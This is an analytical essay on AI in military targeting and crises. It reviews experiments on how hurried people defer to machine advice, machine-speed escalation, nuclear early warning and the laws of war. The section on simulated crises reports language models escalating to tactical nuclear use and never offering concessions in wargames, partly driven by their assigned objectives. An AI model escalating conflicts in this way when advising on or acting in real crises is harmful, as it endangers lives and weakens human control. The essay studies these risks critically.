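The Patriot crew's error is usually described as automation bias, but the Vincennes crew's looks more like algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice when the advice is right. The reports of 20-second reviews in Gaza caused alarm partly because people assumed that hurried reviewers make the same kind of mistake as the Patriot crew. Two accidents can't show whether that assumption is correct, because the crews differed in much more than the time they had. The Vincennes, for instance, was also fighting Iranian gunboats. A better test is to give people the same task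 with different amounts of time.

### When giving way is sensible

People in a hurry may follow a machine more often for a good reason. Suppose an analyst and a program each judge whether a truck is a missile launcher, and their mistakes are unrelated. The program is right with probability m and the analyst with probability h. They disagree when exactly one of them is right, so the chance that it is the program is

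m(1 − h) / [m(1 − h) + h(1 − m)]

Suppose the program is right 90 per cent of the time. An unhurried analyst who is right 95 per cent of the time should usually overrule it when they disagree, because the program is right in only 32 per cent of those cases. If a ten-second limit lowers the analyst's accuracy to 80 per cent, the program is right in 69 per cent of disagreements, and the analyst should usually defer to it.

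When the deadline is this short, deferring to the program makes sense, because the analyst's own hurried judgment is wrong one time in five and the program is wrong one time in ten. But an analyst who always defers lets through every mistake the program makes, so the review is useless. With enough time, the same analyst would have been wrong only one time in twenty. A short deadline can therefore remove the benefit of human review even if the reviewer has no bias.

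This also means that a rise in agreement under time pressure proves little. Researchers need to know how often people accept incorrect advice and reject correct advice.

### Experiments that vary the deadline

Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, had people screen X-ray images of luggage for 4.5 or 9 seconds. Some worked alone, and others had an automated aid of high or low reliability. In one experiment, the aid gave its advice before people inspected the image, and the shorter limit worsened performance with or without the aid. In the other, the advice came afterward, and the shorter limit worsened performance only for those working alone. The order may have mattered because people who had already looked at the image had an opinion to compare with the advice.

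In both experiments, people with the aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone. Time pressure could therefore help by making people stop overruling a good machine. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes a 2009 study by Rice and Keller that found this effect. Operators with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than it, while hurried operators followed the aid and matched or beat it. Rieger and Manzey found no such benefit.

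The clearest evidence that time pressure makes people worse at using advice comes from *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?* (Tatasciore and Loft). Participants chose which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission by accepting or rejecting a program's suggestion. When they had 12 seconds to decide instead of 25, they used the suggestions less accurately. This included catching fewer of the program's errors, according to *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025). More information about how the program worked improved people's decisions but did not make up for the harm from the shorter deadline.

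In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) tested 129 Americans recruited online. Participants saw two faces for two, five or ten seconds and said whether both belonged to the same person. They then saw the answer of a simulated recognition system, which they knew to be right 92.3 per cent of the time, and gave a final answer. The table's figures for people working alone are calculated from the published averages. The last column gives the relative fall in accuracy after people saw a wrong answer from the system.

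| Viewing time | Right alone | Right after advice | Answers changed | Fall in accuracy after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% | 31% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% | 45% |
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% | 44% |

People changed their answers about a fifth more often with a two-second limit than with a ten-second one. But their first answers were also wrong about 15 per cent more often, so they probably made most of the extra changes because they had more mistakes to correct. Anyone who always copied the system's answer would have done better than the average participant at every time limit.

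The differences between time limits in the last column were not statistically significant, although they look worrying. Each participant saw only two wrong answers from the system at each limit, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Participants' confidence in their own answers seemed to matter more. When the system was wrong, they switched to its answer in 33 per cent of cases where they had guessed at first, but in only 7 per cent where they had felt certain.

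People can also ask a machine for more help without letting it solve the problem for them. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues studied people matching missiles to missions while the requirements changed late in the task. Under time pressure, the planners used the automation more often, but the researchers found no significant change in how the planners solved the problem.

### Belgian officers with four seconds

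Unlike the participants described above, those in an experiment by Salatino and colleagues had to decide whether to kill people in a simulation. The 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy played drone operators deciding whether to attack. They had either 15 seconds or four to decide, and worked with or without AI advice. Some scenarios clearly justified an attack and others clearly did not. In a third group, an attack would kill enemies but endanger civilians or infrastructure, while holding back could endanger allied troops.

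Participants attacked in 96 per cent of the scenarios that clearly justified it, 2 per cent of those that did not, and 60 per cent of the morally difficult ones. Salatino and colleagues report only one significant influence on these decisions, the type of scenario. AI advice and time pressure made people feel less responsible. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average rating was 75.2 without AI and 69.1 with it, and 73.3 when they had 15 seconds and 70.8 when they had four.

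Salatino and colleagues take the drop in responsibility ratings under time pressure as support for the idea that pressure may lead people to rely too much on machines. The attack decisions don't show such overreliance, and the drop was only about two and a half points on a 200-point scale. The lower ratings may also be accurate, because someone with four seconds to decide has less control over the outcome. It would be more worrying if people who felt less responsible also began to take less care, but a single session can't show whether that happens.

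The follow-up, *Split-Second Decisions*, tested deference more directly by making some of the AI's suggestions obviously wrong. Cadets and officers were more likely to make a wrong or morally questionable choice when the AI recommended it, but time pressure did not strengthen this effect, as the researchers had expected it would. Participants again felt less responsible when working with the AI, especially under time pressure, though they seemed to adjust this feeling when the AI was wrong.

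This is good evidence against the simplest fear, that any soldier in a hurry will do whatever the screen suggests. It is weaker evidence about mistakes that are hard to spot. Four seconds may be enough to notice that a suggestion is absurd, but not to notice that a plan relies on a sensor unsuited to the weather. The morally difficult scenarios can't show whether people catch such mistakes, because the scenarios have no agreed answer. Officers who reviewed them beforehand chose to attack only 20 per cent of the time.

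### Do soldiers trust machines too much?

Other military experiments have compared trust in AI with trust in people. Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tails. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians of similar age and education from nine countries. Each participant gave an answer, saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer.

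In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 3.9 per cent of trials and civilians in 9 per cent. These figures understate how often wrong advice changed people's answers, because they include the roughly half of trials in which the AI was right. In trials where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as sex and knowledge of AI.

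The civilians had more reason to take advice, because in practice rounds with no time limit they identified only 52 per cent of aircraft correctly, barely better than chance, while the cadets identified 77 per cent. The gap in following wrong advice remained after the researchers adjusted for this difference in accuracy. However, the cadets took the test in 2025 and the civilians in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot like ChatGPT, so military training may not explain all of the gap.

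Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make algorithm aversion far more common than automation bias. This figure is probably too high. They say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer. But 236 cadets did five easy rounds each, and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, which gives about 524 trials with advice. The analysis includes 516 trials, so it seems to count nearly all of these, including those in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, a cadet who was right and kept the answer after the AI agreed would count as having rejected correct advice.

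More encouragingly, cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when they learned that the source had been tested extensively, and in 4.6 per cent when it was still in testing. Whether the source was an AI or a person made almost no difference. It is sensible to trust a well-tested source more, provided that what the cadets hear about its testing is true.

The experiment does not show how a deadline affects deference to the machine. Participants had either ten or seven seconds, but the researchers also varied how much of the aircraft was visible, and they did not compare results by time limit.

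*Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, is a much larger study. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real targeting system and used it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers rather than the AI, especially if many civilians might die. More detailed information closed the gap. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

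Participants' reluctance to approve the AI's proposed strikes has been called algorithm aversion, but refusing a strike is only a mistake if the strike was justified. If many of the strikes were not, the participants who doubted the AI showed good judgment. For the same reason, it is unclear whether the extra information improved participants' decisions or only made them more willing to approve strikes. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, a laboratory study of people assigning uncrewed vehicles, people given more information about the automated aid checked it less often and did not make more accurate decisions.

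The Israeli result also seems to conflict with the accounts of officers approving Lavender's suggestions in 20 seconds. A reader of Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), a blog post about the study, pointed this out and asked whether the participants behaved differently because they knew researchers were watching. They may have, but an officer could also be wary of AI when considering one strike in an experiment and still approve hundreds quickly when superiors expect it. Another reader, who had gone through the study's results, noted that participants who felt vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes. In a war, such feelings could outweigh doubts about the software.

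### Labels that people ignored

In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) had 54 Australian trainee officers operate a simulated remote gun. The trainees watched 20-second clips of a stranger approaching friendly soldiers and decided whether to shoot. On-screen labels, like those an image-recognition system would produce, were right, wrong or absent. The trainees made the right decision 77.6 per cent of the time, and the labels had no significant effect.

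The researchers suspected the footage was too clear for anyone to need labels, so they blurred it for another 27 trainees. Accuracy fell to 69.4 per cent, but the labels still made no significant difference. More trainees did say that the labels had influenced them. With only 27 people, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

Many of the trainees' mistakes came from trusting their own eyes, which looks more like the Vincennes case than the Patriot case. In one set of clear clips, a stranger in military clothing took out either a rifle or an oddly shaped camera. When the label on the screen was wrong, the chance of a right decision in the researchers' model was 94 per cent for the rifle and 32 per cent for the camera, so about two trainees in three would have shot someone holding a camera. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe the trainees as hesitant to shoot, which is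 hard to reconcile with that figure. The trainees mostly felt sure of their decisions, even the wrong ones.

Many trainees also said they stopped trusting the labels after noticing one mistake. Time pressure probably played little part, because some complained that the clips felt too long. The researchers suggest that trainees in more of a hurry might have relied on the labels more.

### Faster intelligence work

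Relying on a machine can also be a good use of limited time. In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) gave 29 German soldiers half an hour to answer questions about a 2017 poison-gas attack in Syria, using only 50 news articles, many of them irrelevant. Most of the soldiers were taking a master's course in intelligence. Fourteen could ask a language model questions and read its summaries, while the other 15 had an ordinary keyword search.

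The soldiers with AI scored 18.2 points on average and the others 11.5. The advantage was clearest on questions with short factual answers, such as how many people were injured, and was not significant on questions that required an argument. The AI group's probability estimates for various claims were also closer to those of seven experienced analysts, who had worked without the AI or a time limit and took almost four hours on average.

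Everyone in the main experiment had the same half hour, so the result shows that AI can help people who are short of time, but not how time pressure affected them. The researchers also did not plant false answers in the tool, and when a machine is mostly right, someone who copies it can score as well as someone who uses it carefully.

### Why the results differ

People seem to rely on a machine least when they can judge the answer for themselves. The Australian trainees could see the object in the stranger's hand, or thought they could. The participants matching faces were often guessing, and they deferred most when they were least sure. Much military software does work that people find hard to check, such as connecting thousands of phone records or drafting a plan for several services. A finding that soldiers trust what they see over a label is therefore weak evidence of how an officer would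 review a name that software has picked from a database.

It also matters whether people form their own view before they see the machine's output. People did so in the experiments by Kahn and colleagues and Hua and colleagues. Rieger and Manzey found that an aid protected people from the effects of hurry when they worked in this order. An analyst using Maven, however, often sees a yellow box around a truck before forming any view of it. The laboratory results may therefore be more favourable to human judgment than the real task would be.

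Higher stakes tend to make people more careful. In the study of uncrewed vehicles and decision risk, participants checked the aid more often and rejected more of its wrong advice when more money was at stake. The Israeli participants' greater reluctance when many civilians were at risk is consistent with this. But checking takes time, so a deadline could leave people just as worried about a mistake and less able to find it. The study of uncrewed vehicles is also limited because money in a laboratory is a weak substitute for lives.

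Mistakes also reduce people's trust in a machine only when people notice them. The Australian trainees saw the wrong labels next to the objects themselves, so they could spot the errors. A reviewer who approves a strike on the wrong man may never find out, and so may have no reason to become more careful. Better software can make this problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied.

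People may think carefully about the first ten strikes they review and much less about the next thousand. The West Point cadets made ten decisions each and the Belgian officers about 180, but a reviewer who took 20 seconds per decision would make 1,440 in an eight-hour shift. Shereshevsky also worries that a higher volume of targets can increase destruction even if people review each one as carefully as before. Armed forces do not have to attack every lawful target, and in the past they often lacked the capacity to do so. Software that finds more targets removes that limit.

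Fatigue may add to the problem. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey studied how sleep-deprived operators use automated aids in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids in States of Sleep Loss*, but the military experiments here mostly used alert people in short sessions. An essay from the Australian Army Research Centre raises a slower danger, that soldiers who leave hard choices to software for long enough may lose the ability to make them. Philosophers call this moral deskilling. A twenty-minute experiment is too short to detect either this loss or the opposite, in which a reviewer learns over several months which of the machine's mistakes to look for.

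### Untested conditions

None of these experiments followed a working targeting staff for weeks while it handled a long queue of decisions with real consequences. None of the military experiments combined short deadlines with plausible, hard-to-find mistakes, which matter most in a review.

The experiments also leave out induced deadlines. In the laboratory, all participants have the same time limit and can't negotiate it. A reviewer facing a quota usually has some choice about how long to look, and can spend three minutes on a doubtful target if they accept falling behind. Quotas may therefore do harm mainly by leading people to look for less time, rather than by making them trust what they have seen more. An experiment with a fixed time limit can't detect this, because the researcher sets how long everyone looks. It would also be useful to know whether officers ask for more time when they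 know that the deadline comes from their own headquarters, and whether commanders grant it.

A better experiment is feasible but would need many decisions. Suppose a shorter deadline raises the share of wrong recommendations that people accept from 10 to 15 per cent. Researchers would need about 700 wrong recommendations at each deadline to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this increase, even if every decision were independent. Hua and colleagues had 258. If the software were wrong 10 per cent of the time, getting 700 wrong recommendations would take 7,000 decisions per deadline, or 140 for each of 50 analysts. If it were wrong 3 per cent of the time, it would take more than 23,000 decisions per deadline.

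## Can decisions at machine speed start or widen a war?

The people in those experiments were hurried, but they still made decisions. If two opposing forces each let software respond to the other's moves, they could exchange several moves before a person on either side makes a decision. No war is known to have started this way, so the evidence comes from comparisons, games and simulations.

### Thirteen moves in 26 seconds

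In a hypothetical case, two navies, A and B, have uncrewed boats in a disputed strait. One of A's boats detects one of B's approaching, switches on its targeting radar and calls in two more boats for protection. B's software treats targeting radar as a sign that usually comes before a shot, so it moves B's boats into firing positions. A's software then classifies that move as preparation for an attack. Neither side's commanders want a fight, and each program is only following rules for self-defence.

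Suppose each move has a strength, from 1 for switching on the radar to 10 for opening fire, and each program responds with a move 20 per cent stronger than the one it has just detected. After n responses the strength is 1.2^n, which passes 10 at the thirteenth response. At two seconds per response, the boats open fire after 26 seconds. If staff officers took an hour over each response, the escalation would take 13 hours, which would give an admiral time to telephone the other side.

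The exchange grows because each response is stronger than the last. Slow human staffs can escalate in the same way, but machine speed removes the chance to stop. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a system can do before a person can correct it. If the officers in the strait need two minutes to notice and intervene, the programs can make 60 moves before they do. The boats will hold their fire until then only if each response is less than about 4 per cent stronger than the one before.

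One cautious side may be enough to stop an exchange from escalating. If A's program answers each move 20 per cent more strongly and B's 20 per cent less strongly, each pair of moves multiplies the strength by 1.2 × 0.8, or 0.96, and the exchange dies out. Breaking Defense reports that experts in a tabletop game run by two American think tanks came to a similar view, concluding that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for uncrewed craft even if China rejects or ignores them.

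Burgess Laird, a researcher at the American institute RAND, warns in *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020) that weapons programmed to exploit every tactical opportunity might respond to a lull by attacking harder, even if the other side had paused to make room for talks. Laird also expects states that fear losing their forces within seconds to feel pressure to strike first.

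Laird adds that getting inside the OODA loop of a nuclear-armed state is different from getting inside that of Iraq or Serbia. Boyd wanted an opponent too confused to cope with events, but a nuclear-armed opponent in that condition may still have working missiles.

Something like the first step in an escalation has happened by accident between two American units. The day after a Patriot battery shot down the British Tornado in 2003, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16. The pilot fired on the radar and destroyed it, according to Scharre. Nobody died, and the exchange went no further because both units were on the same side.

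### How far the flash crash resembles a war

Scharre uses the US stock market crash of 6 May 2010 to show what could happen when opposing military systems meet. The Dow Jones share index lost nearly 10 per cent of its value in minutes. US regulators traced the start of the crash to an automated program that made sales in 20 minutes that would normally have taken several hours. High-frequency trading programs then reacted to the falling price and to one another. Other researchers dispute parts of this account, and in 2015 US prosecutors charged a London trader with using algorithms to manipulate the market. Scharre concludes that automated trading at least made the crash worse.

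Part of the comparison with financial trading holds up well. In both fields, competitors keep their algorithms secret, so nobody can test in advance how two of them will interact. Predictable programs can also be manipulated, and a military enemy has more reason to manipulate them than a trader does.

The comparison with financial markets does not extend to the remedy. After the crash, regulators pursued circuit breakers, which halt trading when a price falls too fast, and on one day in August 2015 more than 1,000 of them tripped. Circuit breakers work because an exchange can make every trader stop at once. In war, as Scharre puts it, "there is no arbiter to call 'time out'". A navy that switches off its own boats cannot switch off the enemy's, and it may lose its boats while it waits.

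Prices also regained most of their losses within the hour, but sailors' deaths cannot be reversed. CNAS (2021), from the think tank where Scharre works, adds that combat too fast for people to follow could make a war harder to end as well as to contain.

A more reassuring difference is that most military exchanges leave somebody a few minutes to intervene, because boats and aircraft take time to travel, whereas a trade is finished as soon as the computers agree on it. Cyberattacks, and boats already in range of each other, leave much less time. But militaries may have fewer chances to learn from small failures than trading firms, whose programs interact constantly, because opposing weapons might interact for the first time in the crisis itself.

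### RAND's wargame

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Wong and colleagues at RAND, explored the idea in a game. Wong explains in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that China was the dominant power in its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and every side had AI and autonomous systems. The designers had wondered whether robots might destroy one another without anyone caring much. Instead, the fighting escalated until people died, and Wong recalls that "it was a different game after that". The machines had escalated in ways the human players did not expect and could not manage.

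To show resolve, players also changed how much autonomy their systems had. A government that hands more control to its machines looks more willing to fight, but it also gives up some of its ability to stop. The researchers also concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones. A likely reason is that anyone attacking a crewed force must expect to kill people.

This was one exploratory game, so it shows that such escalation is conceivable but gives little evidence of how likely it is. The autonomous systems were imaginary, so someone had to assume how they would behave. A single game also provides no comparison, such as the same crisis with slower machines, to show how much of the escalation came from speed. RAND recommended more games. Laird co-wrote the report, so the commentary and the game are not independent findings.

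### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers can now run far more war games by having language models play the leaders. These studies test a different danger from the one posed by the boats in the strait. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, but a model could still draft the assessments and options that those people read.

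Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play 21 nuclear crisis games over a total of 329 turns. On each turn, both players announced an intention and then chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action could differ from the announced intention. In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. The table shows the share of each model's games in which it reached a given level.

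| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars were accidents. The simulation occasionally replaced a player's move with a more extreme one, and the opponent could not tell that this had happened. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and a large but limited nuclear campaign in the other. No model ever chose one of the eight options that involved a concession. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

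GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. This is weaker evidence about speed than it looks, because the deadline was a final turn, not a limit on how long the model could compute. A player who is losing on the last turn has little left to lose and no later response to fear, and people in that position gamble too. Payne also acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the effects of the deadlines and the scenarios are hard to separate. The closest real equivalent to such a deadline would be an ultimatum, or an adviser who insists that the chance to act will soon be gone.

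*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, found far less nuclear use. It tested eight models on 151 scenarios, varying the wording and which country had the leading role. Each model answered the resulting 9,514 questions five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models could choose not to escalate, or could threaten or use conventional or nuclear force.

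ERNIE 4.5 chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 per cent of its answers, the lowest share, and GLM-4.7 did so in 23 per cent, the highest. Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B fell in between. Almost all of these nuclear answers were threats. No model chose nuclear use in more than 1.9 per cent of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it.

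Some of the gap between the two studies arises because one counts single answers and the other counts whole games. Payne's games had two players and lasted about 16 turns, or about 31 decisions per game. If each decision had an independent 1.9 per cent chance of nuclear use, 45 per cent of games would include it. A low rate per answer can therefore become an alarming risk over a whole crisis. But 45 per cent is still well below the 95 per cent in Payne's games, so something about the game or its models must also contribute to the gap.

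The escalation may come from the instructions the AI players are given. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), by two analysts at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, describes a game in which AI players handled a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states. The players found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. Then League and Dawson told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players began using nuclear weapons. Payne's transcripts fit this explanation, since Claude justified one escalation by citing its role as the aggressor and an instruction saying that the opportunity might not come again.

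League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their players wrote their own moves, whereas Payne's chose from a list. They therefore cannot say which difference mattered, though they estimate that a few hundred runs of one model would settle the question. Even if they are right about objectives, that is not very reassuring, because a headquarters would normally give its planning software an objective.

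The answers were also inconsistent. Five runs of the same crisis question all agreed in only 43 per cent of cases. In 24 per cent of cases, and 42 per cent for DeepSeek, a model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. A staff officer who asked only once would not know that the next answer might be the opposite. Officers in a real crisis might well write that the state's survival is at stake and raise a strategic nuclear strike as an option. Adding sentences like these increased DeepSeek's rate of nuclear answers by 8.3 percentage points and GPT-5.2's by 4.2.

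Neither study included human players, so neither shows that models are more dangerous than people. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared older language models with national security experts in a fictional US-China crisis. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts', according to Jensen and colleagues. Another 2024 study, summarised by Stanford HAI, found some escalation in all five models it tested. The models in both 2024 studies have since been superseded, and current ones may not behave the same way.

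### Four minutes sooner, six minutes of checking

Nuclear early warning is the clearest case of a time limit that commanders cannot extend. A missile typically takes less than 30 minutes from launch to impact. Supporters of AI want it to recognise a launch in sensor data sooner and with fewer errors, which would give leaders more time to think.

Amoroso and colleagues reply that officers may have to use the time AI saves to check its warnings. A system with an excellent test record can still produce a rare false alarm, and a single false alarm could start a nuclear war. AI can also make mistakes that no human observer would make, so officers cannot rely on their sense of what usually goes wrong. Checking takes longer because it is hard to see how the software reached its conclusion.

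Suppose a missile has a flight time of 28 minutes. The existing system sends an alert after seven minutes, and officers spend five minutes checking it. The AI sends its alert four minutes sooner, but officers need six more minutes to check it.

| | Existing system | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Alert arrives | minute 7 | minute 3 |
| Checking takes | 5 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Checking ends | minute 12 | minute 14 |
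| Time left for leaders | 16 minutes | 14 minutes |

Leaders end up with two minutes less. In general, they gain time only if the extra checking takes less time than the AI saves. Officers could avoid the loss by waking the leaders at minute three and checking the alert while they assemble, but then more false alarms would reach people who can order a launch. Officers could also skip the extra checks, which would give leaders 20 minutes to consider a less reliable alert. Amoroso and colleagues give no measured times, so it is unclear whether checking takes longer than the AI saves.

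The answer also depends on what the alert sets off. Sirens and interceptors need not wait for the extra six minutes of checking, but a nuclear response must. A missile fired across the Korean peninsula can land within minutes. Ariga (2026), in *Integrated Technologies, Fragmented Governance*, describes how a warning there would probably pass through automated processing, data links and command networks before reaching a person. Each layer speeds up the warning but also gives an attacker another place to interfere.

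### Petrov's five missiles

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, was supposed to report an attack to his superiors. He reported a malfunction instead, because he thought a first strike with only five missiles made no sense. The system's satellites had in fact mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for launches.

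The satellites reported five missiles, but it was Petrov who knew that a real first strike was unlikely to involve so few. Invented numbers can illustrate how much this knowledge lowered the chance that the attack was real. Suppose an alarm at such a tense time had a 1 in 100 chance of being real, and that a real first strike would appear as only five missiles one time in 100, while a malfunction would do so half the time. The chance that the attack was real then falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 5,000.

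The Soviets could have used the hotline to ask the Americans whether they had launched an attack, but the answer would have been almost useless. As Scharre points out, the United States would have denied an attack either way.

Scharre thinks an autonomous system in Petrov's place would have done "whatever it was programmed to do". Its designers could have programmed it to distrust warnings of small attacks, but only if they had thought of that beforehand, and they had not foreseen the sunlight that caused the false alarm. A current language model could probably write out Petrov's argument, but it might not do so every time, because the models in the study by Jensen and colleagues often changed their answers.

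Petrov's case shows the value of a check that draws on knowledge the sensor does not provide. It does not prove that he prevented a war, because it is unclear what his superiors would have done with a report of an attack. Nor does it prove that a person is always a reliable safeguard, because people are inconsistent too. Another officer might have followed the rules, and the crew of the Vincennes rejected a correct identification.

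### When quicker warning calms a crisis

A government that trusts its warning system to detect an attack, and expects enough of its forces to survive one, has no need to act on a suspicion. Better information has calmed fears before, as when American intelligence found in 1961 that the supposed Soviet lead in missiles did not exist. In January 1995 Russian radar crews mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile, and the alarm reached President Yeltsin. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice had not reached the crews. Software that matched the radar track to the notice could have ended the alarm almost at once.

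The same skill at finding things can also frighten a rival. Suppose the launcher by the wood carries a nuclear missile and is one of 20. If the enemy can find and destroy each one with a probability of 50 per cent, the chance of losing all 20 is about one in a million. At 95 per cent, it is 36 per cent. The owner can then no longer count on being able to retaliate, and has a reason to fire early or to let the crews fire without asking. (This assumes that each launcher's fate is independent of the others', which a sudden attack on a common command post would change for the worse.)

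Laird imagines a war in the Baltic around 2030 in which swarms of NATO drones attack air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory on the Baltic coast. NATO would see this as part of a conventional campaign. But Russia relies on some of the same networks for its nuclear forces, so its leaders might mistake the attack for the start of an attempt to disarm them, and might escalate while they still could.

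Quicker warning is therefore most likely to calm a crisis when both sides' forces can survive a first strike and leaders use the extra minutes to check the alert. It is most dangerous when a force would lose its weapons by waiting, or when the alert triggers an automatic response. The kind of information matters just as much. A government has a reason to wait if it knows its rival has not launched, but a reason to strike first if it knows where all the rival's launchers are. The same satellites and software can provide both kinds of information, so a state that improves its warning may look to its rival as if it is preparing to strike.

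## What rules and designs keep human judgment effective when time is short?

Officers checking a missile alert have a few minutes, and their government can't give them more. A headquarters reviewing a list of target buildings usually has as long as its commander allows. The laws of war apply to both, but no treaty sets a minimum time for a review. Those laws matter more once the Pentagon's "any lawful use" terms stop AI suppliers from setting their own limits.

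### What the law asks of a hurried reviewer

The duty of distinction allows a force to attack only fighters and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack even on a military target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. A short deadline most directly threatens the duty of precaution, which requires a force to take care beforehand that an attack meets both rules.

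Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires those who "plan or decide upon" an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. They must also choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Under other articles, attackers must, when in doubt, treat a person as a civilian and presume that a school or a house is not in military use. The United States, Israel and Iran have not joined the protocol, but the American and Israeli governments accept a duty to take feasible precautions under customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

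When Britain ratified Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires feasible precautions in attack, it defined "feasible" as what is "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. A missile-defence crew that has only forty seconds to decide therefore doesn't break the law just by deciding that quickly. But the duty to take precautions also covers preparation. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the war crimes prosecutor called the duty "high but not absolute" and expected commanders to set up an effective system for gathering intelligence on targets.

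The treaty does not mention quotas or self-imposed deadlines, but the words "plan or decide upon" cover the person who set the timetable, and for that person a longer check was practicable. An analyst who has 20 seconds per name may therefore have done everything feasible even though the commander who allowed only 20 seconds has not. A commander might argue that the day's timetable is one of the circumstances at the time, but if that were enough, any commander could make a proper check infeasible by ordering more strikes.

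A deadline that a force sets for itself can still have a military reason, such as surprise. The fairest test of such a deadline is what the force would have lost by waiting. It would have lost the chance to strike a launcher that was about to drive off, but it might have lost nothing if the target was one building among many on a naval base.

Amoroso and colleagues conclude that the reported Israeli practice in Gaza breached the duty of precaution. They add that a force that knows its software is wrong in about 10 per cent of cases accepts the "virtual certainty" of hitting people it may not attack, which they consider a breach of distinction and proportionality and possibly a war crime. Both conclusions depend on anonymous accounts that the Israeli military disputes. If those accounts are right, the argument about precaution is strong, because the army set the pace itself. The argument about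 the error rate needs more care, because the law judges each attack by what the attacker knew or could feasibly have found out, and even a force that is wrong once in a thousand strikes is virtually certain to hit somebody unlawfully in a campaign of 13,000. But an error rate of one in ten leaves real doubt about every name, and under the protocol a person whose status is in doubt must be treated as a civilian.

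### Can AI make armed forces more careful?

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants new binding rules. It and the UN are asking states to ban weapons whose effects the operator cannot predict and autonomous weapons that target people (JURIST, *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules*, 2026). An ICRC expert objected that such weapons reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations". A panel at the RCRC Conference (2022), a Red Cross and Red Crescent meeting, set out the ICRC's recommendations for all other autonomous weapons, which are limits on targets, duration, area, scale and situations of use. The ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, told the UN Security Council on 24 November 2026 that no weapon or technology should put the fighting "beyond the limits of human control" (ICRC, 2026).

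Other lawyers expect AI to improve compliance. Marco Sassòli, a law professor in Geneva, argued in 2014 that a machine feels neither fear nor hatred and can hold its fire longer than a soldier whose life is at risk. The US government listed other benefits in a 2018 paper for UN talks, including munitions that deactivate themselves and better estimates of civilian harm.

If these lawyers are right about the technology, the law becomes more demanding, because a check that takes software two seconds is feasible even when a person would have needed an hour. After the strike on the school in Minab, Palantir added a function to Maven that flags inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. A commander who has that function could hardly argue that using it is impracticable.

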